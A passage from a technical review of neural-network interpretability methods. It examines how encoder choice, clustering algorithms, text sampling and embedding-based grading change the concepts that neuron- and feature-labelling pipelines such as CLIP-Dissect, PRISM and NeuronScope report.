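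Oikarinen and Weng found that human labels and SigLIP typically gave similar concepts for individual neurons, often with higher weights in the SigLIP version, but in some of their examples the two gave different kinds of concept. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the concepts from human labels included "coral reef", "fish" and "digital clock". SigLIP also gave "digital clock", but added "fluorescent", "darkness", "aquarium" and "diving". "Fluorescent" and "darkness" suggest that aquariums and digital clocks share the property of being bright against a dark background. ImageNet has no class for that property, so the human-label version could only list objects that tend to have it.

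Yan and colleagues compared Network Dissection, which relies on regions that people outlined, with CLIP-Dissect on the same ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and more abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", while Network Dissection mostly named concrete things. CLIP-Dissect also found some concepts that Network Dissection missed, including "birding" for one neuron.

The tools use different vocabularies, so this result doesn't show that CLIP biases descriptions toward abstract concepts. A tool can output "fostering" only if that word is on its list. CLIP-Dissect's default list of 20,000 common English words contains many abstract ones, whereas Network Dissection relies on labeled images, and nobody can outline "fostering" in a photograph. CLIP may still explain why that word was chosen from the list. The tools also use different similarity measures, and only Network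 Dissection takes into account where in the image the neuron responds.

In further tests, Yan and colleagues gave both tools the Broden images and concepts, which removes the difference in vocabulary. They also measured label stability on three networks, as the share of resamples in which the most frequent label came up. On ResNet-50, this share was 79% for Network Dissection and 67% for CLIP-Dissect. On a vision transformer, the figures were 91% and 51%. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, CLIP-Dissect was more stable, at 54% compared with 28% for Network Dissection. Labels based on human annotation are therefore not always more stable than labels based on an encoder.

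Tests by Dreyer and colleagues suggest that whether human annotations or embedding models work better for labeling neurons depends on the kind of concept. They compared INVERT, which matches neurons to human annotations, with SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect, which use embedding models. INVERT had the highest average score over five classifiers when the labels were ImageNet class names, with 0.74 against 0.71 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.67 for SemanticLens. On Paco, a dataset of object parts and attributes, INVERT averaged only 0.36, against 0.48 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.51 for SemanticLens. INVERT also uses its own matching rule, so the annotations may not explain the whole difference.

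### The nearest evidence for text

No published experiment appears to swap the encoder in a pipeline that describes a language model's features. The closest substitute is clustering ordinary texts with several encoders. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) does this while testing a variant of k-means that periodically replaces each cluster's centre with the embedding of a written summary. The paper also reports results for plain k-means with four encoders on texts that people had already sorted into categories.

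The table gives the accuracy of plain k-means. Accuracy is the share of texts in the right category after the best one-to-one matching of clusters to categories. CLINC contains requests to a digital assistant, sorted by what the user wants. GoEmo contains comments sorted by emotion. MASSIVE contains spoken-style commands, sorted here by subject area.

| Encoder | CLINC | GoEmo | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
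| DistilBERT | 53.9% | 17.8% | 44.4% |
| S-BERT | 76.9% | 13.7% | 58.2% |
| e5-large | 73.8% | 22.8% | 58.4% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 77.3% | 20.7% | 59.4% |

Switching encoders changed accuracy on CLINC by up to 23 percentage points. Replacing cluster centres with summaries from a large language model added only one to three points, whichever encoder was used. Most of the 23-point gap is between DistilBERT, a general language model not originally trained to compare texts, and three encoders built for that purpose. Those three scored within four points of each other on CLINC and almost the same on MASSIVE.

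S-BERT was nearly the best encoder on CLINC, but it came last on the emotion dataset GoEmo, behind even DistilBERT. This fits the earlier evidence that encoders capture subject matter better than tone. An encoder's overall reputation is therefore a poor guide to how well it will group examples of a feature that responds to how something is written.

As with the image-labelling scores, similar accuracy does not imply similar groups. On CLINC, text-embedding-3-small placed 77.3% of the texts correctly and S-BERT 76.9%. These percentages add up to 154.2, so at least 54.2% of the texts must be right in both groupings. The groupings could agree or differ on the other 45.8%. On GoEmo the accuracies are so low that two encoders might not place any of the same texts correctly. Diaz-Rodriguez reports how well each grouping matches the human categories, but not how well the groupings match each other.

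Unlike a feature's activating examples, these texts fall into a number of categories known in advance, which people chose because they are easy to recognise. The texts are also mostly much shorter than PRISM's excerpts. The text experiment uses no target network, so it can show that groupings depend on the encoder, but not that PRISM's descriptions would change. The language model that reads the groups might describe the same concept even if the groupings changed.

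### Do encoders converge?

The best argument that the choice of encoder matters little is that capable models are becoming more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts are like shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at much the same structure.

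To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues ran the same inputs through two models and found each input's nearest neighbours in both. If $S_A(x)$ and $S_B(x)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $x$, the alignment is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(x_i)\cap S_B(x_i)|}{k}$$

Image models that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than weaker ones. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with image models, although neither kind was trained on the other's data.

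If the hypothesis is right, swapping one strong encoder for another should have less effect as encoders improve. The CLIP-Dissect results, where three encoders scored almost the same, fit this prediction, as do the similar results of the three purpose-built text encoders on CLINC and MASSIVE.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that different text encoders organise their spaces in related ways. Its method, vec2vec, translates vectors from one encoder's space into another's through a learned intermediate space that both share. It is trained without any examples of the same text embedded by both encoders. Training rewards translations that resemble the target encoder's own vectors, return close to their starting point when translated back, and preserve the similarities between texts. In the best cases, the translated vectors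 had an average cosine of 0.92 with the vectors the target encoder produces for the same texts.

Neither result shows that an interpretability pipeline would give the same output with both encoders. The highest alignment Huh and colleagues found between language and image models was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, and they left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Two image encoders trained in similar ways should agree much more, so the figure is better evidence about the hypothesis than about any particular swap.

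A cosine of 0.92 is also weaker evidence than it seems that a translation preserves fine distinctions. One encoder in Cao's tests gave a sentence and its negation a cosine of 0.94, so a translation that counts as a good match can be further from its target than a sentence is from its negation.

Even encoders whose vectors translate into each other exactly can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a feature is polysemantic. This happens in the theory section's negation example, where translation is exact because the two encoders differ only in scaling. Being able to translate between two encoders shows that they contain similar information, but they may still weight it differently.

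Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of alignment rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours differed. Clarity scores, k-means and any rule with a fixed cut-off all use these distances. On this evidence, two encoders could rank the same examples as most alike and still give different results on whether a neuron is polysemantic.

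Text encoders also seem to agree more about frequent words than rare ones, probably because each model has less training data for rare ones. An experiment that swaps the embedding model but tests mainly common concepts, such as dogs and cars, would then understate the swap's effect on specialised concepts.

Encoders can also become more like each other without becoming more like people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that image models do not capture all the levels at which people organise concepts, from fine distinctions to broad categories. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of car makes and models but might miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large metal vehicles. A labelling tool that uses such an encoder could therefore label neurons with narrow roles well but neurons that respond to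 a broad category poorly.

That study trained a model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust existing image encoders. The adjusted encoders matched people better on a wide range of tasks. An original encoder and its adjusted version would make a good pair for a swap because they share an architecture and most of their training, so any change in a neuron's label would come from the adjustment.

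If encoders do converge, a swap that leaves a pipeline's results unchanged becomes less informative, because both encoders may miss the same distinction. For example, all eight general-purpose encoders in Cao's tests had trouble with negation, to varying degrees. A swap that changes the results still shows that the choice of encoder matters.

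## Sensitivity to clustering, sampling and other pipeline settings

Resampling the probing images can change a pipeline's results even when the encoder stays the same. The clustering method, the number of groups, the sample of texts and the language model that writes the descriptions can also change which concepts a tool reports. Researchers have tested these settings more often than they have swapped encoders, though mostly in pipelines that differ from PRISM in other ways.

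### How clustering methods create, merge and drop concepts

K-means works best when the data form compact, roughly round groups of similar size and the analyst knows how many there are. If a feature has two triggers and the analyst asks for five groups, k-means has to split at least one trigger's examples, and the labelling step may then describe a distinction that does not matter to the feature. If the feature has seven triggers, at least one of the five groups has to mix examples from different triggers. K-means also assigns every example to a group, even outliers.

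Agglomerative clustering starts with each point on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The analyst cuts the tree at a chosen number of groups or a chosen distance. A *linkage rule* defines how close two groups are. Ward linkage merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance between points and their group's centre, which k-means also tries to minimise. If groups $A$ and $B$ have mean vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, merging them adds

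$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

Ward linkage multiplies the squared distance between two groups' centroids by the product of the group sizes divided by their sum, so it tends to merge small groups early. Suppose 1,000 excerpts form two groups of 490 and one of 20, and the analyst cuts the tree at two groups. The size factor is 245 for the two large groups but only about 19 for the small group and a large one. Ward linkage therefore keeps the rare concept separate only if it lies more than about 3.6 times as far from the large groups as they lie from each other. Average linkage uses the mean distance between the members of two groups, with no size factor. It is better at keeping rare concepts separate, but it can also leave a few stray excerpts as their own group.

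HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and does not need the number of groups in advance. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which uses it to sort publications by topic, describes its logic in three steps. The program first finds each point's core distance $c_i$, the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, which is large where points are sparse. It then replaces the distance between any two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ with

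$$\max\{c_i,\ c_j,\ \|x_i-x_j\|\}$$

so a point in a sparse region becomes distant even from its nearest neighbour. Finally, it links all the points in the shortest possible network, examines which groups form at each level of density, and keeps the stable ones. It labels the remaining points "noise".

HDBSCAN can return a single group or none at all, as *Clustering without clusters* (2026) points out in a study of brain recordings. This helps when a feature has only one meaning. But HDBSCAN can also drop a concept whose examples are few or very varied. A concept with fewer examples than the minimum group size set by the analyst cannot form a group.

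Points that such a method leaves out may still form real groups. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) used DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN, to sort university students by their course histories, and the algorithm labelled 26.5% of them as noise. Clustering only those students revealed at least two clearly separate groups. An interpretability tool that describes only the main clusters would miss concepts that appear only among the points labelled as noise.

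### Comparisons of clustering methods

Kleinberg's theorem implies that every clustering method has drawbacks, so the choice between methods depends on which drawbacks matter for the concepts in a language model. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared k-means with Ward linkage on word vectors from BERT, the target network, and so used no separate encoder.

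They needed a space in which they knew some of the right answers, so they first trained BERT further on tagging tasks, such as labelling each word's part of speech. The last layer should then separate words by their tags. Each method divided its vectors into 600 groups, and a group counted as aligned if at least 95% of its words had the same tag. *Alignment* is the share of aligned groups, *coverage* is the share of tags with at least one aligned group, and the overall score is the average of the two. The table gives both measures for the last layer, using the same words for both methods.

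| Tags | Alignment, Ward | Alignment, k-means | Coverage, Ward | Coverage, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Grammatical role (CCG) | 67.2% | 70.5% | 22.6% | 23.6% |
| Meaning category | 46.8% | 58.8% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

K-means did at least as well as Ward linkage on every measure. It needed about 14 GB of memory for 906,000 words, while Ward linkage needed about 450 GB for 245,000. Ward linkage produced more small groups, with a median group size of 275 words against 319 for k-means, and a longer tail of large ones.

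Alignment and coverage measure whether each group is pure, but not whether a concept is split across groups. A method could split plural nouns into fifty pure groups without lowering its score. With 600 groups and only a few dozen part-of-speech tags, a lot of splitting is unavoidable.

In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) got the opposite result using measures that penalise both splitting and merging. They clustered 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns, using vectors from a larger version of BERT, and compared the groups with WordNet, a database that sorts words into sets of synonyms. Precision falls when a method groups nouns that share no concept, and recall falls when it separates nouns that do. When they clustered all occurrences at once, agglomerative clustering had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.60, while k-means had 0.48 and 0.65. When they clustered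 each noun's occurrences first and then merged across nouns, the combined scores were closer, at 0.66 for agglomerative clustering and 0.64 for k-means.

K-means therefore did worse mainly because it grouped unrelated nouns. Liétard and colleagues conclude that the groups in BERT's layers are not as round as k-means requires. Concept size may also matter, since their data had about 14 occurrences per WordNet concept, whereas a part-of-speech tag in the other experiment covered thousands of words on average. The agglomerative methods differed too, because Liétard and colleagues cut their tree at a distance threshold instead of fixing the number of groups.

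Giving each noun its own group scored 0.61, slightly above both methods that clustered everything at once, because 88% of the concepts appeared with only one noun. Clustering helped on the other 12% of concepts.

The best evidence about group size comes from speech, where, in any language, a few words are very common and most are rare. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) cut 4.5 hours of recorded English at the true word boundaries and used WavLM, a speech model, to give each spoken word a vector. Each clustering method divided the same vectors into 8,372 groups, the number of different words in the recordings.

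K-means produced groups of nearly equal size. The words within each group sounded fairly similar, with a similarity score of 88%, close to the 91% for average linkage. But on a measure of how well instances of the same word stayed together, k-means scored only 26%, against 53% for average linkage and 54% for a method based on a network of similar pairs. K-means had split common words across many groups, even though it had the right number of groups. It also scored about half as high as average linkage on this measure for Afrikaans (14% against 26%) and French (10% against 22%).

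These vectors represent sound, and a tool that makes five groups may behave differently from one that makes thousands. Still, the result suggests that when a feature has one common trigger and several rare ones, k-means may split the common trigger across several groups and combine the rare ones. The groups for the common trigger would look clean, so the error would be hard to notice. "Agglomerative clustering" is also too broad a description of a pipeline, because average linkage avoided the equal sizes here, but Ward linkage favours compact groups much as k-means does.

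### How many groups?

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered about 210,000 word vectors with Ward linkage. They tried two standard methods for choosing the number of groups: the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding groups stops improving the fit by much, and the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Neither gave reliable results, so they settled on 1,000 groups by trial, aiming to avoid many groups with over 1,000 words or many with fewer than five different words.

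Three annotators then examined 279 of the groups and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. For 187 groups, they also considered whether the group would still be meaningful if merged with its nearest relative in the tree, and judged that 142 (75.9%) would. One such pair was decimal numbers used in percentages and decimal numbers used for sums of money. With fewer groups, the method would have found "decimal numbers", which is also a sensible concept. The annotators' approval is good evidence that the groups are not arbitrary, but it cannot show that 1,000 is the right number. Hawasly and colleagues later relied on this work when they chose 600.

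PRISM always makes five groups. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* argues that a fixed number balances readability with coverage, and that the polysemanticity score will show if some groups are nearly the same. This is a reasonable answer for cases where five groups are too many, but it does not help when five are too few.

The score also depends on how k-means distributes the groups between triggers. Suppose a neuron has two triggers, and two descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 if they describe the same trigger and 0.3 if they don't. If k-means gives three groups to one trigger and two to the other, four of the ten pairs of descriptions concern the same trigger, and the average similarity is 0.54. If it gives four groups to one trigger and one to the other, six pairs concern the same trigger, and the average rises to 0.66. The neuron then seems less polysemantic, although it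 has the same two triggers.

*NeuronScope* lets the number of groups vary. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of a neuron from its activating texts and splits them into single conditions, each beginning with words like "This neuron activates when". The encoder, text-embedding-3-small, embeds these conditions rather than pieces of the original texts. HDBSCAN groups them with a minimum size of two, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes its description.

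The average number of concepts per neuron ranged from 4.5 to 5.5 across four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. PRISM would have reported five descriptions for each of these neurons. But the number of concepts found depends on how GPT-4o writes the conditions as well as on the neuron. With a minimum group size of two, ten conditions can form at most five groups, and a trigger that GPT-4o mentions only once can be treated as noise. If GPT-4o rephrases the same trigger many times, those versions may form more than one group.

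An example in the paper may show both problems. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, one of GPT-4o's initial explanations is about words for calculation, such as "Compute". None of the six final explanations mentions calculation, while three concern comments in program code or the "#" sign that often marks them. HDBSCAN may have dropped the calculation concept, but the example does not prove it, because the printed list of conditions seems incomplete. A final explanation about faulty code matches none of the 16 conditions shown. The last stage of NeuronScope could not have restored a lost concept, since it rewrites each explanation to predict activations better without adding new groups.

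HDBSCAN's own settings also affect the results. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how alike language models' open-ended answers are, reports 11,760 runs on 12 topics with different values for the minimum group size and for a second setting that controls how density is measured. The conclusion that each topic had more than two groups held in 89% of the runs, and most of the exceptions had a large minimum group size. The exact number of groups was less certain. A claim that a neuron responds to several things may therefore be reliable even when the exact number is not.

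The encoder can also determine how much of the data HDBSCAN uses. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) reports that HDBSCAN left out 4.4% of paper abstracts with the encoder MPNet and 7.3% with MiniLM. When short statements extracted from the papers replaced the abstracts, HDBSCAN left out as much as 49% with MiniLM and nearly 74% with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. K-means, which assigns every example to a group with any encoder, matched the papers' known categories far better, probably because the vectors had no clear gaps between dense regions. Swapping encoders in a pipeline with HDBSCAN could make concepts disappear because the new vectors are more evenly spread, even if the new encoder represents those concepts well.

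### Which texts reach the pipeline

The sample of texts can matter as much as the clustering method. When Hawasly and colleagues gave k-means 906,000 words instead of 245,000, coverage of the part-of-speech tags rose from 60.0% to 75.5%. Switching from Ward linkage to k-means on the smaller sample had not changed coverage.

Filtering can have an even larger effect. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, removing words that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times reduced coverage from 55.6% to 28.9%, but alignment only from 27.5% to 22.2%. A likely reason is that some parts of speech, such as articles, consist of a few very common words, so the filter removes nearly all their examples.

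Dalvi and colleagues also removed articles, prepositions and similar words, along with any word that occurred either just once or more than ten times. Their annotators assigned 174 labels, of which 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. Those proportions partly reflect BERT, but the filter ruled out finding concepts like "indefinite articles", which PRISM reported for a neuron in GPT-2 XL.

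### Variation without a sentence encoder

The most thorough test of pipeline settings is in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a simpler procedure that finds concepts without clustering or a sentence encoder. A language model reads up to ten texts that activate an SAE feature and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a language model uses it to make predictions or judgements about other texts.

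The target networks were Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model about fifty times larger. The experiments used four scores:

- *Simulation* is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those that the language model predicts from the description.
- *Detection* measures how well the language model can tell activating texts from random ones.
- *Fuzzing* measures how well it can judge whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
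- *Purity* measures whether the texts that activate the feature most are the ones that express the described concept.

The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used texts from four corpora: the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. They made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated each feature most. Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description, and the researchers scored three paraphrases of each description as well as the original. For comparison, they also tested three SAE architectures. Each experiment covered about 160 to 270 features.

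The table gives the share of variance that the paper attributes to each source.

| Target network and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
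| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Pipeline choices together mattered more than architecture on every score for both networks. The paper's main text gives different figures for simulation on Pythia, with 59% for the random draw and under 7% for architecture, but the draw matters far more than architecture in both sets of figures. Architecture was not always negligible, and for detection on Apertus it mattered more than the explainer or the paraphrase.

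Each row adds up to about 100% with nothing left for differences between features, even though the statistical model includes a term for them. The percentages therefore seem to compare the five sources only with one another. A separate measure, the intraclass correlation, takes features into account:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

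Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score when the pipeline changes. An ICC near 1 means the score mostly reflects the feature. The ICC for simulation was slightly below zero across random draws on both networks, but across paraphrases it was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. Fuzzing was unreliable even across paraphrases, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27.

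The draw had a large effect on simulation scores, and the five draws ranked in the same order on both networks. Their average scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and -0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and -0.13 on Apertus. If the differences came from each feature separately getting luckier examples in some draws than in others, they should mostly average out over some 240 features, and they should not favour the same draws in two unrelated networks. Something shared by all the features in a draw, such as the choice or order of the texts used for scoring, probably moved the scores. The researchers also suspect the scoring texts, because the descriptions stayed similar across draws.

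The rankings of features also changed between draws, which matters more than a uniform shift in scores to someone who compares features within one draw. For simulation, the top tens of two draws shared slightly fewer features on Pythia than the roughly 0.4 expected by chance, and the overlap on Apertus was also at about the level of chance. Rewording the descriptions, by contrast, left roughly seven of the top ten features in place on Pythia and nine on Apertus. Fuzzing was the most consistent score across draws, with two or three shared features. An analyst who studies only the ten "most interpretable" features could therefore choose an almost entirely different set after another draw.

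The descriptions sometimes changed too. For one Apertus feature, different draws produced "Biographical information, often including names" and "Proper nouns, often names of people, places". The explainer described a Pythia feature as product and service descriptions when given texts from the Pile, but as "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" when given Wikipedia texts. A similar change after an encoder swap could be mistaken for an effect of the encoder.

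Some of the variation between corpora may be informative. One Pythia feature seemed to respond to infectious bacteria in the Pile and to computer viruses in GitHub code, and both descriptions predicted its activations well. The feature may represent infection in a broad sense, which no single corpus would reveal. The researchers are therefore less concerned about low agreement between corpora than between draws from the same corpus. But they found almost no overlap in the top ten features for simulation between the Pile and C4, both collections of general text.

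### Separating the encoder's effect from the background

The variation that van der Ben and colleagues measured occurs before any encoder is used, so it provides a baseline that encoder effects should exceed. But their figures do not transfer directly to PRISM. They mostly concern the scores of descriptions, while the encoder question is mainly about which concepts the descriptions name. PRISM also starts from 1,000 excerpts per feature, so resampling them would probably change its results less than redrawing a set of ten texts would. The baseline therefore has to be measured separately for each pipeline.

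One way to do this is to run encoders $A$ and $B$ on several independent samples of texts. Let $\bar D_{AB}$ be the average disagreement between runs with different encoders and different samples, measured for example by the share of concepts that only one run finds. Let $\bar D_{AA}$ and $\bar D_{BB}$ be the average disagreement between runs with the same encoder and different samples. The extra disagreement due to the encoder is then

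$$\Delta=\bar D_{AB}-\tfrac12\bigl(\bar D_{AA}+\bar D_{BB}\bigr)$$

If runs with different encoders differ on 50% of concepts and runs with the same encoder differ on 40%, changing the encoder adds only 10 percentage points. A researcher who saw only the 50% figure would greatly overestimate the encoder's influence.

Running both encoders on the same texts is still useful because it can detect a small effect that differences between samples would hide. It shows whether the encoder changes the results, while $\Delta$ shows how large the change is compared with ordinary variation. The variance study proposes a similar stability check, in which an analyst varies one factor and treats scores as unreliable if the average ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as often as expected by chance. It recommends random draws as the default factor, but the same check would work with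 the encoder as the factor.

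## Controls with known answers, and embedding models used as graders

A pipeline that returns the same labels with every encoder and every sample of texts can still be wrong. To check its labels, researchers need features whose meaning they already know. The last layer of an image classifier has one such neuron per class. Training pushes the "sea lion" neuron to respond to sea lions, so its correct label is "sea lion". A researcher can run a labelling tool on these neurons and count how often it gives the correct label.

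Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect this way in 2022. With the class names as the concept set, it gave exactly the right name to 95.0% of ResNet-50's 1,000 ImageNet class neurons, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The result depended heavily on the rest of the pipeline. With the same encoder but cosine similarity instead of SoftWPMI as the matching rule, accuracy was 15.9%. With SoftWPMI and the small CIFAR-100 photographs as probing images, it was 46.2%.

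This test is easy for CLIP because ImageNet classes are mostly things that people photograph and name in captions, and CLIP learned from captioned photographs. A neuron in a hidden layer may respond to a texture, a camera artefact or something that has no name. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) warn in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. A tool that passes the test may therefore still fail on less familiar concepts, although failure on class names clearly shows a problem with the tool.

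### Two encoders grade the same labels

Exact matching gives no credit for "couch" when the answer is "sofa", and it cannot grade a tool like MILAN, which writes free text. Oikarinen and Weng therefore also measured the cosine similarity between each label and the correct class name. They used CLIP's text encoder and all-mpnet-base-v2 ("mpnet" below), which was built for comparing sentences. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50.

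| Tool | Probing images | Concept set | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | none | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

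A similar test used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes in Places365, a collection of photographs of places. Broden contains the names of 267 of the 365 classes, so Network Dissection could produce exact matches for those classes. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05% of the neurons for those 267 classes and Network Dissection for 43.82%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's human annotations. The average similarity of CLIP-Dissect's labels to the correct names was 0.91 when measured with CLIP and 0.70 when measured with mpnet.

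Much of the gap between 0.91 and 0.70 comes from the scales of the two encoders. An exact match scores 1 with either, so they can differ only on the wrong labels. If $p$ is the share of exact matches and $\bar s$ the average similarity, the wrong labels have an average similarity of

$$\frac{\bar s-p}{1-p}$$

If all the Places365 averages cover the same 267 neurons, this is 0.79 for CLIP and 0.29 for mpnet. CLIP seems to give even poor labels a high score. On ImageNet, it gave Network Dissection 0.69, although Broden lacks the ImageNet class names. A similarity of 0.91 therefore does not mean that the labels are 91% right, and it is hard to interpret without the score of random labels for comparison.

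Scale cannot explain everything, though. If the two encoders differed only by a linear rescaling that left exact matches at 1, mpnet's average would fall short of 1 by a fixed multiple of CLIP's shortfall. But the multiple is about 3.3 (0.298/0.089) for CLIP-Dissect on Places365 and only about 2.3 for CLIP-Dissect on ImageNet with 20,000 words.

The choice of encoder also changes which baseline scores higher. On ImageNet, MILAN scores above Network Dissection with CLIP but below it with mpnet. A linear rescaling of the scores could not reverse the order of the two averages, although a nonlinear one could. The differences are only about 0.015, so they may not be reliable. The order possibly changes because MILAN writes phrases while Network Dissection picks short labels, and phrasing may affect each encoder's scores differently.

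### When the labeller is also the grader

Using CLIP to grade CLIP-Dissect is circular. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be CLIP's vectors for two labels, scaled to length one, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. For any image vector $I$ of length one, the scores of the two labels differ by at most

$$|I\cdot T_a-I\cdot T_b|\ \le\ \|T_a-T_b\|=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

As $c$ approaches 1, the labelling step can no longer distinguish the labels, and the grade for confusing them, which is $c$, approaches full marks. Grading with CLIP therefore barely penalizes the mistakes that CLIP is most likely to cause. An exact-match test would catch them, and so would a different encoder, unless it blurred the same distinction.

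Oikarinen and Weng's results do not show a consistent bias of this kind. On Places365, switching from Network Dissection to CLIP-Dissect removes about 20% of the shortfall when measured with CLIP, but only 10% when measured with mpnet. Bias would produce such a gap, but the number of wrong labels falls by 25%, which is closer to CLIP's figure. On ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words removes about a third of Network Dissection's shortfall when measured with either encoder. The clearest sign of circularity is still the earlier test of linear explanations, where about half of SigLIP's advantage over human labels disappeared when a CLIP model did the scoring.

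Another weakness of comparing a label with a "correct" text is that the comparison doesn't use the target network. This matters little when the correct text is a class name. For hidden neurons, someone has to write the correct text first, and Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that a single correct description exists for many of them.

Oikarinen and Weng also tried a test that covers hidden neurons and does involve the target network. For each image, they found the neuron in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the predicted class. They then guessed the image's class by choosing the class name most similar to that neuron's label. They averaged the CLIP and mpnet similarities, so CLIP supplied half of the grade. CLIP-Dissect's labels led to the right class for 10.3% of images, Network Dissection's for 3.4% and MILAN's for 2.3%. Even perfect labels would not reach 100%, because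 the neuron that contributes most may represent something other than the class, such as its usual background.

### Embedding-based scores for text features

For language models, Paulo and colleagues (2024) proposed *embedding scoring* in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It treats a feature's description as a search query. An encoder embeds the description $d$, some texts $x^+$ that activate the feature and some texts $x^-$ that do not. The score is the chance that an activating text lies closer to the description:

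$$P\bigl(\cos(e(d),e(x^+))>\cos(e(d),e(x^-))\bigr)$$

Embedding scoring takes little compute, since no language model has to process the texts, and it uses the feature's real activations. But it is limited by the encoder's weaknesses. Suppose a feature responds to negated sentences, most of its activating examples come from medical reports, and the encoder barely distinguishes negated sentences from affirmative ones. If the other texts are random web pages, the description "medical reports" will score close to 1 and "negated sentences" perhaps not much above 0.5. If the other texts were affirmative medical sentences, "medical reports" would lose its advantage, but "negated sentences" would still score about 0.5.

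Other scores don't use the description and instead measure how similar a feature's activating texts are to each other. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduce two such scores in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, along with ClassifSAE, an SAE for language models that classify texts. They argue that human ratings are hard to reproduce and that ratings by a language model depend on the prompt.

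Le Bail and colleagues' ConceptSim applies SemanticLens's clarity score to sentences instead of image crops. It is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of sentences that activate a feature, computed with a small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. To choose the activating sentences, they split the feature's activations into a high and a low group at the point that minimises the variation within the groups. When they average over features, they weight each one by its number of sentence pairs so that a feature with three near-identical sentences does not inflate the result.

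SentenceSim instead lists each sentence's most strongly activated features (five in the experiments) and measures how similar two sentences are when their lists share $k$ features. If the features are meaningful, similarity should rise with $k$. It rose more for ClassifSAE's features than for those of the other methods.

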